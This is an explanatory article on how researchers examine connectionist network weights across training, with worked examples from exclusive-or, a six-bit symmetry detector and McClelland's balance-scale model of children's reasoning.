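# Examining Connection Weights Across Learning to Understand How Neural Networks Perform

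## What connection weights are and how they can be followed through learning

A connectionist network, or artificial neural network, is a computing system made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit adds up the numbers that reach it and sends on a single number, its activation. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that expresses the connection's strength. The weight multiplies the sending unit's activation on the way to the receiving unit. A positive weight pushes the receiving unit's activation up, a negative weight pushes it down, and a weight of zero has the same effect as no connection.

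A training procedure sets the weights by starting from small random values and changing them a little at a time until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist models of development*, describe the weights as the store of the knowledge that underlies processing. They are therefore the obvious place to look for an explanation of what a trained network does, but they are hard to interpret. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a textbook chapter on models of child development, explains that the whole matrix of connections carries what the network has learned, so a single value such as 0.015 or −0.23 often means nothing by itself. For this reason, researchers have used diagrams and statistical summaries. They have applied these at several points in training because the finished weights do not show the order in which they developed.

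### A network small enough to compute by hand

Most networks have layers. Input units hold the data, output units give the answer, and between them are hidden units, whose roles are learned rather than set by the designer. One example is a network with two inputs, two hidden units (A and B) and one output unit, partway through training on the exclusive-or task, in which the output should be 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, treat this as the classic problem for hidden units. The patterns that overlap least, such as "both on" and "both off", require the same output, and a network without hidden units cannot solve the task.

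| Receiving unit | First incoming weight | Second incoming weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit A | 2 (from input 1) | 2 (from input 2) | −1 |
| Hidden unit B | 2 (from input 1) | 2 (from input 2) | −3 |
| Output unit | 3 (from A) | −3 (from B) | −1 |

The bias is a constant that the unit adds to its total. It acts like the weight from an extra unit that is always on, and training changes it like any other weight. Each unit then passes its total z through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 and gives 0.5 at zero.

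A forward pass computes the activations one layer at a time. With input 1 on and input 2 off, the total at A is 2×1 + 2×0 − 1 = 1 and the total at B is 2×1 + 2×0 − 3 = −1. The logistic function turns these into activations of 0.731 and 0.269. The output unit's total is then 3×0.731 − 3×0.269 − 1 = 0.386, which gives an activation of 0.595. The output is also 0.595 when only input 2 is on, and it is 0.417 when both inputs are on or both are off. All four outputs are on the correct side of 0.5, but only slightly.

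Learning means reducing the loss, the measure of how wrong the outputs are. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, take half the sum of the squared differences between actual and desired outputs, over all output units and all training cases. For the case above that is ½(0.595 − 1)² = 0.082. Their rule changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss E with respect to that weight,

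Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w,

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If one pictures a landscape whose height at every setting of the weights is the loss, the rule takes a step downhill.

The slopes come from backpropagation, which works from the output back towards the input. For a logistic output unit with activation o and target t, the error signal is δ = (t − o)·o·(1 − o), here 0.405 × 0.595 × 0.405 = 0.097. For a hidden unit with activation a, the error signal is a(1 − a) times the sum, over the units it feeds, of each unit's error signal times the connecting weight. For A this is 0.731 × 0.269 × 3 × 0.097 = 0.057. Each weight then changes by ε times the error signal of the receiving unit times the activation of the sending unit. With ε = 0.5, the weight from A to the output rises from 3 to 3.036, and the weight from input 1 to A rises from 2 to 2.029. The weights from input 2 do not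 change because that input was off. After the full step, the output for this pattern is 0.630.

The same step also raises the output for "both off" from 0.417 to 0.436, when it should fall. One remedy, which Rumelhart and colleagues used in their 1986 experiments, is to add up the slopes over all the training cases before changing any weights. One pass through all the training cases is called an epoch, although Munakata and McClelland note that some modellers use the word for a randomly chosen batch of cases.

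The logistic function's derivative, o(1 − o), is largest when a unit's output o is 0.5, so weights change fastest around units whose output is near the middle of its range. The function reaches 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so Rumelhart and colleagues set targets of 0.1 and 0.9. Weights can also grow without improving the network's answers, as in a run on exclusive-or shown in their chapter. After 6,587 presentations of each pattern, the network was stuck with an output of 0.5 for two of the four patterns, and further training only enlarged the weights.

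### Weights, weight paths and activations

A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment in training. An analyst with a series of checkpoints can examine the weights directly, either individually or as weight matrices. A weight matrix is the table of all the weights from one layer to the next. In the example, the matrix from inputs to hidden units has four entries, all equal to 2.

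An analyst can also list all the weights together and treat the list as a single point in a space with one dimension for every weight. Counting biases, the example network is a point in nine dimensions. The point moves during training, and its track is the weight path. An analyst who studies the path looks at how far and in which directions the whole network has moved, rather than at what any one connection does. The path depends on the training procedure as well as the task. For instance, Rumelhart and colleagues added a momentum term, which carries over a fraction (about 0.9) of the previous weight change and so smooths out zigzags across narrow valleys in the loss.

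To study activations instead, the analyst freezes the weights, presents a set of inputs and records the activation of each hidden unit. Each input yields one point in a space with one dimension per hidden unit. In the example, the points (A, B) are (0.269, 0.047) for "both off", (0.731, 0.269) for either input alone, and (0.953, 0.731) for "both on". These values depend on the chosen inputs and on the weights that lead into the hidden layer, but not on the weights that lead out of it. If the weight from A to the output unit went from 3 to 30, the network's output would change drastically, but the hidden activations would stay the same.

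Most of the classic cluster and component analyses examined activations. Bullinaria's *Analyzing the Internal Representations of Trained Neural Networks* reviews both methods and applies them to patterns of hidden unit activation. The earlier work it cites, including Sejnowski and Rosenberg's clustering for the reading network NETtalk and Elman's work on sentence prediction, also analyzed hidden unit activations. The resulting trees and scatter plots are indirect evidence about the weights, because they show what the frozen weights do to the inputs the analyst chose.

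### Tools for the weights themselves

The simplest way to examine weights is to draw them. A Hinton diagram, named after Geoffrey Hinton, shows each weight as a square, white for positive and black for negative, with an area proportional to the size of the weight. A weight of −4 becomes a black square twice as wide as the white square for a weight of 1. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues printed such a diagram for a network that had learned two family trees, one English and one Italian, showing the weights from 24 input units, one for each person, to six hidden units. One hidden unit separated the English from the Italians, another coded a person's generation, and another coded the branch of the family. The network had to learn these features, because the input identified each person only by a separate unit.

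That diagram is easy to read partly because the researchers shrank all the weights by 0.2 per cent after every weight change, so a weight could stay large only if it kept reducing the error. Without this decay, the diagram would be harder to trust, because a large square might show a weight left over from the random start.

For larger matrices squares are not enough. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

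W = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern over the sending units, and each u is a pattern over the receiving units. All these patterns have length 1. The v patterns are at right angles to one another, and so are the u patterns. The singular value s measures how strongly the input pattern v produces the output pattern u. The superscript T means the vector is written as a row, so each product uvᵀ is a matrix.

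The input-to-hidden matrix of the example, with its four 2s, has only one part: v = (0.707, 0.707), u = (0.707, 0.707), strength 4. Both hidden units therefore respond only to the sum of the two inputs, and on the input side A and B differ only in their biases. Now suppose that at a later checkpoint the weights into A are (3, 1) and those into B are (1, 3). The old part remains at strength 4, and there is a new part, at strength 2, through which the difference between the inputs drives A up and B down. The SVD thus describes the change in all four weights as the addition of one part. It covers only the totals, not what the logistic function does to them.

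### Tools for sets of points

Hierarchical cluster analysis and principal component analysis both work on a set of points, which can be activations, with one point for each input, or weight vectors, with one point for each checkpoint.

Hierarchical clustering starts with each point in its own group. The analyst chooses a distance measure, commonly Euclidean distance, d = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)², and joins the two nearest groups. The analyst then calculates the distance from the new group to each of the others (one common rule is to average over all pairs of members) and again joins the two nearest groups. This repeats until one group remains. The result is a tree in which the height of each join is the distance between the two groups joined.

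Clustering the example's hidden activations joins "input 1 only" and "input 2 only" first, at distance zero. Their input patterns are √2 apart, the largest distance in the set, so the hidden layer has brought them together, as the task requires. "Both off" and "both on" are each 0.51 from this pair, so the next join is a tie, and whichever way the program breaks it, the tree will show a grouping that is not in the activations. More seriously, Bullinaria found that clustering can misplace exceptional items that the network itself handles correctly.

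Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which a set of points varies most. The recipe starts with the covariance matrix,

Sᵢⱼ = Σ (pᵢ − p̄ᵢ)(pⱼ − p̄ⱼ),

where pᵢ is coordinate i of a point, p̄ᵢ is the mean of that coordinate, and the sum runs over all the points. The principal directions are the eigenvectors of S, the vectors v that S stretches without turning, so that Sv = λv. Each eigenvalue λ measures the variation along its direction. (Many textbooks divide S by the number of points. This rescales all the eigenvalues alike and changes neither the directions nor the shares.)

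Consider a network with two inputs, one output unit and no bias, hence two weights, and suppose that training left four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ minus its mean (0.8) | w₂ minus its mean (0.4) | Position on component 1 | Position on component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
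| 4 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

Squaring the deviations and adding them gives S₁₁ = 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.84 and S₂₂ = 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.36. Multiplying them pairwise and adding the products gives S₁₂ = 0.07 + 0.03 − 0.03 + 0.25 = 0.32. The eigenvalues solve (0.84 − λ)(0.36 − λ) − 0.32² = 0, which simplifies to λ² − 1.2λ + 0.2 = 0, so they are 1.0 and 0.2. For λ = 1.0, Sv = λv holds only when the first entry of v is twice the second, so the first principal direction is (0.894, 0.447). It accounts for 1.0/1.2, or 83 per cent, of the variation.

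Training mostly raised the two weights together, with w₁ rising twice as fast as w₂, but the path also bent, and the second component captures that bend. The calculation doesn't use the order of the checkpoints, which shows only when someone connects the points in sequence. The 83 per cent is also somewhat suspect, because a set of n points can vary along at most n − 1 components. Four checkpoints of a network with a million weights would therefore fit into three dimensions however training had changed the weights.

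PCA and SVD are closely related. In the SVD of a matrix of deviations with one row for each checkpoint, the v patterns are the principal directions and the squared singular values are the eigenvalues. The same calculation with inputs in place of checkpoints and hidden activations in place of weights gives the kind of PCA that Bullinaria describes. Two studies can therefore both report principal components but have analysed quite different data.

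### Two kinds of phase-space portrait

A phase-space portrait plots how the state of a system moves over time, along with the points where it settles and the points it moves away from. For networks the phrase is ambiguous, because two things move. Munakata and McClelland give them separate equations. In processing time, while the network works on one input, the total input to unit i follows

d netᵢ/dt = k(Σⱼ aⱼwᵢⱼ − netᵢ),

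with the weights w fixed and k setting the speed. In training time the weights move, by dwᵢⱼ/dt = ε aⱼδᵢ, the rule worked through above.

A single unit that feeds its activation back to itself shows how the training-time and processing-time portraits are connected. Let the feedback weight be w and the bias −w/2, so that each new activation is σ(wa − w/2), where a is the old one. With w = 2, a start at 0.6 leads to 0.550, then 0.525, and on towards 0.5, as does every other start. With w = 10, a start at 0.6 leads to 0.731, 0.910, 0.984 and finally about 0.993, while a start at 0.4 falls to about 0.007, so the unit can settle near either of two values. The change happens at w = 4, where the slope of the curve at 0.5, which equals w/4, passes 1. The processing-time portrait has one resting point below that value of w and three above it, the middle one unstable. A training-time portrait would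 show only a small change in the weight, such as from 3.9 to 4.1, as it crossed this threshold.

A processing-time portrait shows little about a plain layered network, because modellers usually collapse the settling of activations into a single step. It is informative when connections run in loops. The resting points of such a network, called attractors, depend on the weights, and Munakata and McClelland add that the weights depend on the learning rule. A training-time portrait can be drawn for any network, using weights or principal components of the weight path as axes. Its resting points are where the loss is flat.

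### Different weights, same function

All of this works best within a single training run. Comparing weights between runs is harder, as the exclusive-or network shows. Exchanging its hidden units gives A the bias −3 and the outgoing weight −3, and gives B the bias −1 and the outgoing weight 3. The output unit then adds the same two numbers in the other order, so the network computes exactly the same function. This is permutation symmetry, and *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) states that it holds for any activation function.

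Reversing the signs of some weights can also leave a network's answers unchanged. Some networks use tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, instead of the logistic function. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a hidden unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it does not change the network's output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. With the logistic function, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the old outgoing weight must also be added to the output unit's bias. Applied to B, this gives incoming weights of −2 and −2, a bias of 3, an outgoing weight of 3 and an output bias of −1 − 3 = −4. With input 1 on, B now has activation 0.731, the output total is 3×0.731 + 3×0.731 − 4 = 0.386, and the answer is 0.595, as before. B used to come on when both inputs were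 on, but now it goes off.

Two hidden units thus allow 2 orderings times 4 choices of sign, or eight settings of the weights for one function. Ten hidden units allow 10! × 2¹⁰, about 3.7 billion. With several hidden layers, the counts multiply. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), the number of reorderings alone is at least the product of the factorials of the layer widths. *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces* worked out the structure of these transformations for tanh networks in 1993. In networks of ReLU units, which pass positive totals on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, the weights can also be rescaled continuously. Doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights going out leaves the function unchanged, so the size of the weights in one layer has no fixed meaning by itself.

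These equivalent settings are far apart. As points in nine dimensions, the original exclusive-or network and its copy with A and B exchanged are 8.94 apart, while each is only 6.71 from the origin. Someone comparing the weights naively would conclude that the networks are very different. Averaging the weights is worse, because the two outgoing weights, 3 and −3, average to zero and the resulting network gives 0.269 for every input.

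Independent training runs routinely give the same role to different hidden units. Training has to begin from random weights because, as Rumelhart and colleagues explain, hidden units that start out identical receive identical error signals and can never become different. Chance therefore determines which unit takes on which role, and a new seed, the setting that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the examples, reassigns the roles at random. A hidden unit remains the same unit from one checkpoint to the next within a run, but the label "hidden unit 7" does not identify the same unit in two different runs.

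One response is to match the networks' units before comparing them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, give three algorithms that reorder one network's units to align it with another. After reordering, they could join two independently trained image-recognition networks by a straight line in weight space along which the loss did not rise above its level at the ends. They also report a counterexample, so alignment does not always succeed. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) discusses changing a network's design instead, so that its hidden units are no longer interchangeable.

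Another approach is to compare only quantities that the symmetries don't change. Reordering hidden units or flipping their signs doesn't change the singular values of the matrix that leads into them. It also preserves the distances between activation patterns, and therefore cluster trees and the shares of variation in a PCA of activations. This advantage of analysing activations is limited, because adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weight is zero may change every distance in activation space without changing the network's function. Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two ReLU hidden units on exclusive-or and obtained six distinct solutions, in two families that solved the task by computing different functions. By adding redundant units that left a network's function unchanged, they could make the similarities between its activation patterns nearly uncorrelated with those of the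 original network. They could also make two networks with different functions look much alike.

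## A symmetry detector whose weights can be read one by one

A single weight rarely means much on its own, except in some very small networks. One such network appears in the 1986 letter in which Rumelhart and colleagues presented backpropagation. It had to tell whether a row of six binary inputs reads the same from both ends, as 101101 does and 100101 does not. Only 8 of the 64 possible patterns are symmetric.

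No input is informative by itself, because each one is on in half of the symmetric patterns and half of the asymmetric ones. Any weighted sum of the inputs therefore has the same average over the two groups, so no threshold can separate them and the task requires hidden units. Rumelhart and colleagues used two hidden units between the six inputs and the single output, which makes 14 weights and three biases. They started the weights at random values between −0.3 and 0.3 and set the learning rate to 0.1 and the momentum to 0.9. The network took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 patterns to learn the task.

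### How the finished weights solve the task

Call the hidden units A and B. From the first input to the last, the weights into A are 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2. Mirrored inputs have equal and opposite weights, so the total reaching A is

14.2(x₁ − x₆) − 3.6(x₂ − x₅) + 7.2(x₃ − x₄) + bias,

where each x is 1 or 0. If the pattern is symmetric, every bracket is zero and only the bias remains. The weights into B have the same sizes as those into A, to within 0.1, but the opposite signs, so B also receives only its bias. Both biases are negative, which keeps both units off. The output unit has a bias of 6.4, so it comes on unless something turns it off.

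In an asymmetric pattern, the brackets have a nonzero sum. If the sum is positive, A turns on, and if it is negative, B does. Either one turns the output off through a weight of −8.8. One hidden unit would not be enough. The logistic function only rises, so a unit that turns on for positive sums stays off for negative ones.

This works only if the brackets never cancel each other, and the sizes of the weights ensure that they don't. The sizes are 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2, very nearly in the ratio 1:2:4, like the place values of a binary number. The first three inputs can form eight patterns, and A's weights turn these into eight different sums: −3.6, 0, 3.6, 7.2, 10.6, 14.2, 17.8 and 21.4. The last three inputs, taken from the outside in, subtract a number from the same list. The result is zero only if the two halves mirror each other.

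The table shows the arithmetic for three patterns, using a hidden bias of −1 and treating B as an exact mirror of A. Any bias between about −0.6 and −2.4 would put every pattern on the correct side of 0.5.

| Pattern | Weighted sum at A, before the bias | Activation of A | Activation of B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 (symmetric) | 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| 100101 (asymmetric) | 14.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = −7.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
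| 110100 (asymmetric) | 14.2 − 3.6 − 7.2 = 3.4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The last pattern is among the hardest to classify because the two inputs differ in all three mirrored pairs, but the pairs' contributions nearly cancel. Their sum is 3.4, the smallest non-zero sum that any pattern produces. If the weight sizes were in the ratio 1:2:3, the sum would be exactly zero, and the network would wrongly classify the pattern as symmetric.

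Ratios other than 1:2:4 also work. Three sizes fail only if two of them are equal or the largest is the sum of the other two, so 2:3:4 would work, though it would need larger weights overall to keep the smallest non-zero sum as far from zero. The 1:2:4 pattern scales badly. If each further pair of inputs needs a weight twice as large as the last, a 40-bit detector's largest weight will be more than 500,000 times its smallest.

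### Whether other runs find the same solution

In their longer chapter from the same year, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams print the weights of another network trained on the task. It took 1,208 presentations of each pattern, also at a learning rate of 0.1, so the two training figures describe different runs and do not conflict. From the outside in, its weights have sizes of about 3.2, 6.3 and 12.5. The ratio is again close to 1:2:4, but here the largest weights are on the innermost pair, while in the letter they are on the outermost. The task treats the three pairs alike, so any order will do. (The chapter describes the active hidden unit as turning the output *on* for asymmetric patterns. This must be a slip, because its weight to the output is −9.44.)

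The researchers had not expected two hidden units to be enough, and they describe the learned solution as more elegant than those they had thought of themselves. This is a good example of the value of reading weights, since they learned a method from the network. But two printed networks are too few to show how often training arrives at this solution.

*6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, an informal web write-up, reports a repetition of the experiment with 30 seeds. Twenty produced a network that classified all 64 patterns correctly, and 17 of those had the 1:2:4 ratio. The other three solved the task with different weight sizes, at least one pair of which had a ratio between 1.3 and 1.6. The repetition coded the inputs as −1 and +1 and used a higher learning rate and momentum than the 1986 set-up, so its success rate may differ from the original's. The results suggest that 1:2:4 is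 the usual solution but not an inevitable one, and that a third of runs may find no solution.

### Two diagrams for watching weights change

The 1986 publications show the weights at the end of training. Wejchert and Tesauro's *Neural Network Visualization* (1989) described software built at IBM to show the weights as they changed, using the symmetry task as the main example. The paper introduced two diagrams of the weights, and a separate window plotted the output unit's activation.

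The bond diagram follows the network's layout and draws each unit as a circle whose area is proportional to the unit's threshold (the bias with its sign reversed). From each circle, triangles or lines point towards the units it connects to. Their length shows the size of the weight, or the rate at which it is changing, and their colour shows the sign, red for positive and blue for negative. A Hinton diagram leaves out the layout and shows the same weights as squares, with area representing size. *Preliminary Research*, a review of such displays, notes that people judge areas less accurately than lengths. In the symmetry network, the weight of 14.2 would get a square only twice as wide as the weight of 3.6, but a bond four times as long.

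Wejchert and Tesauro first tried the diagram on easier tasks. For a network that had to report whether more than half of its inputs were on, the animation showed small random weights growing into nearly equal positive ones, balanced by a large threshold. They then trained a network only on patterns that were perfectly symmetric or perfectly antisymmetric. A single mirrored pair of inputs is enough to tell these apart, and the learned weights relied on just one pair. In the full symmetry task, the same arrangement appeared on all three pairs at decreasing strengths. Which pair had the largest weights depended on the random starting weights.

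The trajectory diagram follows one hidden unit through training. The unit's six incoming weights define a point in six dimensions, which the program reduces to two dimensions for the screen. It gives each weight a fixed direction from the centre, draws the weight as an arrow along that direction, and adds the arrows end to end. The tip of the last arrow marks the unit's position. Repeating this during training leaves a trail of dots, which the program can colour by error. Later researchers used PCA to choose the directions from the path itself instead of fixing them beforehand.

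Reducing six weights to a position in two dimensions loses information, and the loss can be severe. Wejchert and Tesauro point out that with more than two weights, different sets of weights can give the same position. If the spokes are 60 degrees apart, spokes 1 and 4 point in opposite directions, so adding the same amount to both weights does not move the dot. With this spacing, the weights of hidden unit A put its dot 14.2 from the centre, exactly along spoke 2. A unit with a weight of 14.2 from input 2 and zeros from the other inputs would have its dot in the same place, even though it responds to only one input and unit A compares all six.

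### Signs first, sizes later

Wejchert and Tesauro concluded from the animations that early training mattered most, because the weights into the hidden units acquired their signs then. Later training adjusted their relative sizes. In the symmetry network, this means that mirrored inputs first developed weights of opposite sign, and the 1:2:4 ratio emerged afterwards.

The order makes sense given how training starts. A weight of −0.2 needs only a small change to become positive, whereas a weight of −7 would first have to shrink to zero, losing everything it contributes. The trajectory diagram's ambiguity does not affect this finding, because the bond diagram shows every weight separately. But the evidence is thin, because Wejchert and Tesauro only describe what they saw in the animations. They do not report how many runs they watched, when the last sign change came, or how far the sizes had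 developed by then.

The informal repetition offers some support from a single run. For most of the first 1,000 sweeps, its network classified every pattern as asymmetric, which is correct for 56 of the 64. The loss fell suddenly between about sweeps 800 and 1,000, when, according to the write-up, the hidden units took on the pattern of opposite signs. The network classified all 64 patterns correctly by sweep 1,061, and the ratios between the sizes, which had started between 1 and 1.5, settled at 2 within about 50 sweeps of that sweep. The order matches the earlier finding, but the two stages were close together, and neither source measured the signs and sizes separately over many runs.

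### Matched, mirrored and failed paths

In runs that solved the task, the two hidden units' trails either matched or moved in opposite directions. The mirrored case is the 1986 solution. In the matched case, the units probably differ in their biases, which the diagram leaves out because it plots only the six incoming weights. Two identical hidden units can do no more than one, and one is not enough to solve the task. The sign symmetry described in the previous section can give B the same incoming weights as A, so matched and mirrored trails can belong to networks that compute the same function.

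In failed runs, one unit usually followed a normal path while the other turned onto a completely different one early. Wejchert and Tesauro attribute this to wrong signs on the second unit's weights, which the learning procedure could not correct. Units with very different weights can have the same trail in the projection, so matching trails in the successful runs do not prove that the weights match. This is less of a problem for the failed runs, because if two trails are neither the same nor mirror images, the weights cannot be either.

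A calculation with the finished 1986 weights shows how wrong signs can persist. If B had the wrong signs for inputs 2 and 5 only, its weights from those inputs would match A's. For the pattern 010000, both hidden units would then receive −3.6 and stay off, and the network would wrongly classify the pattern as symmetric, with an output of 0.998. The same would happen for the three other patterns in which input 2 is on, input 5 is off and the remaining pairs agree.

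Backpropagation would do very little to correct these four errors. The logistic function is nearly flat at such extreme values, for both the output unit and the hidden units, so the error signal reaching each hidden unit would be about 0.0002, compared with 0.057 for hidden unit A in the exclusive-or example. A network in this state would get 60 of the 64 patterns right, or 93.75 per cent. Six of the ten failed runs in the informal repetition stalled between 90 and 94 per cent, which is consistent with this explanation but does not show that they failed for this reason.

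Wejchert and Tesauro suggest that learning might improve if the units started off in the "correct" directions. They did not test this, and choosing the right signs requires knowing roughly what the solution looks like. That is possible for symmetry detection, but then there is little need to train a network. Kolen and Pollack's experiments on networks learning simple functions do support intervening at the start of training. They found that the size of the starting weights strongly affected how much the training time varied, and that backpropagation was extremely sensitive to the initial weights. But this sensitivity is also a reason to doubt that starting in roughly the right direction would be enough.

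Rumelhart and colleagues' remedy was instead to make the network larger. They had met poor local minima, settings from which every small change makes the loss worse, only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections created other ways to lower the loss. With one extra hidden unit, a network learned to add two-bit numbers in every run.

This remedy makes the weights harder to read. *Learning Internal Representations* warns that hidden units usually have no simple interpretation, especially when there are more of them than the task requires. The symmetry network is easy to read partly because it has no extra units, which may also be why some of its training runs fail. Large networks were also hard to display. On the workstation Wejchert and Tesauro first used, the software was fast enough for interactive work only up to about 30 weights, and they were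 still looking for methods suited to networks with tens of thousands.

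## A balance-scale network examined at four points in training

The symmetry network's printed weights come from the end of training, and the evidence about how they developed is mostly what a few people saw in animations. The evidence is better for a network James McClelland built in 1989 to model how children learn to judge a balance scale. McClelland and Jenkins (1991), in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections*, printed its connections at four points in training, along with its behaviour after every epoch. They wrote that, to understand how the network's performance changes, "it is helpful to examine the connections in the network at several different points" in learning.

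The task involves physical weights as well as connection weights. From here on, "weight" means a weight on the scale, and "connection" means a weight in the network.

### Siegler's task and four rules

The child sees a beam with evenly spaced pegs on each side of a fulcrum. One peg on each side holds some weights, and a support keeps the beam from moving. The child predicts which side would go down, or whether the beam would balance, if the support were removed. The correct answer depends on torque, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the fulcrum. The side with more torque goes down.

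The psychologist Robert Siegler gave children 24 of these problems, four of each of six types, and proposed that most children follow one of four rules. Under Rule 1, the child considers only the number of weights. Under Rule 2, the child also considers distance, but only when the weights are equal. Under Rule 3, the child always considers both, but has no method for "conflict" problems, in which one side has more weights and the other has the greater distance. Siegler's scoring treats answers to these problems as guesses. Under Rule 4, the child compares torques.

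| Problem type | Example | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 weights at distance 2, against 3 at 2 | right | right | right | right |
| Weight | 4 at 2, against 2 at 2 | right | right | right | right |
| Distance | 3 at 4, against 3 at 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Conflict-weight | 5 at 2, against 2 at 3 | right | right | guess | right |
| Conflict-distance | 3 at 2, against 2 at 5 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
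| Conflict-balance | 4 at 2, against 2 at 4 | wrong | wrong | guess | right |

Each rule predicts which problems a child will get wrong as well as how many. A child who advances from Rule 2 to Rule 3 should even get worse at conflict-weight problems. Siegler found that about 90 per cent of the children he tested fitted one of the rules, meaning that at least about 83 per cent of their answers agreed with it. Younger children typically used Rule 1, and college students used Rule 3 or Rule 4. Development therefore looked like a series of stages, and McClelland wanted to know whether a learning procedure that makes only small adjustments could produce them.

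### The network and its training

The network has 20 input units. Five represent the number of weights on the left, from one to five, another five represent the number on the right, and the other ten represent the distances on the two sides. Each value has its own unit, so the input doesn't indicate that 3 lies between 2 and 4, and the network has to learn this order.

Two of the four hidden units receive only the weight inputs, and the other two receive only the distance inputs. All four connect to two output units, one for "left side down" and one for "right side down". There are 40 connections into the hidden units and eight out of them, plus six biases. When the scale should balance, the target for both outputs is 0.5. If the two outputs differed by more than 0.333, McClelland scored the answer as "down" on the side whose output unit was more active. Otherwise, he scored it as "balance".

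Five possible weights and five possible distances on each side make 625 problems. Weight and distance affect torque in the same way, so the full list would not lead a network to learn about one before the other. McClelland therefore listed every problem with equal distances five times in two of his runs and ten times in the other two. This bias reflected an assumption that children have more experience with weight than with distance as the reason one thing is heavier than another.

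The bias makes Rule 1 a very good approximation. In the 10-to-1 list, 1,000 of the 1,750 entries are weight problems and 100 are distance problems. Rule 1 gives the correct answer for 88 per cent of that list, and for 66 per cent of the 625 problems when each is counted once. Rule 2 would give the correct answer for 94 per cent of the list.

The connections started at random values between −0.5 and 0.5. In each epoch, the procedure drew 100 problems at random from the list, added up the slopes and changed the connections once. By epoch 40, the network had processed 4,000 problems, but its connections had changed only 40 times.

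### What the network did in four runs

For about the first ten epochs, both outputs stayed near 0.5 on every problem, which counted as "balance". After a short transition, the network followed Rule 1 for a number of epochs, ignoring distance. It then went through a brief, unstable Rule 2 phase before its answers to conflict problems became variable. From then on, it mostly fitted Rule 3 and sometimes Rule 4.

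After the initial period, 85 per cent of the tests fitted one of Siegler's rules. This is close to the 90 per cent of children who fitted one, although the network figure comes from repeated tests of four networks rather than from separate individuals. Some of the tests that fitted no rule fell on the border between Rules 1 and 2, which also happens with children. In others the network favoured one side of the scale, which is not typical of children.

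The errors within each rule were also similar to children's, except that the network was much too accurate on conflict-balance problems in the Rule 3 phase. This is probably because both outputs stay near 0.5 when weight and distance push them in opposite directions with about equal force, and the scoring counts that as "balance".

### The connections at epochs 0, 20, 40 and 100

McClelland and Jenkins printed the connections from one of the runs with the 10-to-1 bias. They analysed the connections themselves, although their diagrams also show the activations for one conflict-balance problem.

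At epoch 0, all the connections are small and random. The hidden units' activations have no systematic relation to the amount of weight or the distance, so they don't help predict which side goes down.

At epoch 20, early in the Rule 1 phase, the connections for weight have become organised. One hidden unit now has its most positive connections from large weights on the left and small weights on the right, and its most negative from the reverse. Its activation rises from near 0 to near 1 as the balance of weight moves from right to left. When active, it turns on the "left side down" output and turns off the other output. The second weight unit does the opposite. The network has learned the order of the five weight values, which its input did not encode. Its distance connections have hardly changed.

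By epoch 40 the weight connections are much stronger, and the distance connections have also begun to show an order. The network still answers by Rule 1, so its behaviour alone would not distinguish epoch 40 from epoch 20, but the connections show that it has begun to represent distance.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. In a distance problem the weights on the two sides are equal, so we can assume that their effects cancel out and that the distance units add z to the total of one output and subtract z from the total of the other. The recorded answer stays "balance" as z grows from 0 to 0.69, where the outputs differ by a third, and a small further increase changes it to "down" on the correct side. For example, the outputs are 0.65 and 0.35 at z = 0.6, which counts as "balance", and 0.69 and 0.31 at z = 0.8, which counts as "down".

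By epoch 100, distance can override weight on some conflict problems, but weight still has a slight advantage. With two weights at distance 4 against four at distance 2, the network should give equal outputs, but its output is higher for the side with four weights. The largest connections now have a magnitude of about 6.

The calculation also shows that the scoring partly hides the change before the end of Rule 1. Someone who recorded the raw outputs instead of the three possible answers could have seen distance starting to have an effect. The connections add information about where the change is happening and how far it has gone. Researchers have since found internal change before visible change in other networks, including one that learns modular addition.

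### Why learning is slow, then fast, then slow

McClelland and Jenkins also plotted connection strength over training, measured as the difference between the most positive and the most negative connection into or out of a hidden unit. The curves for weight and distance both rise slowly, then steeply, and then level off, but the distance curve does so later.

They attribute the slow start to the way each layer's learning depends on the other layer. A hidden unit receives its error signal through its connections to the outputs, and a connection of 0.2 passes back a tenth as much as a connection of 2. Weak connections to the outputs therefore slow learning in the connections from the inputs.

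The connections to the outputs have a different difficulty, because their changes depend on the hidden units' activations, which are only weakly related to the correct answer at the start of training. Problems in which the left side should go down and those in which the right side should go down push each connection in opposite directions, so the changes mostly cancel out.

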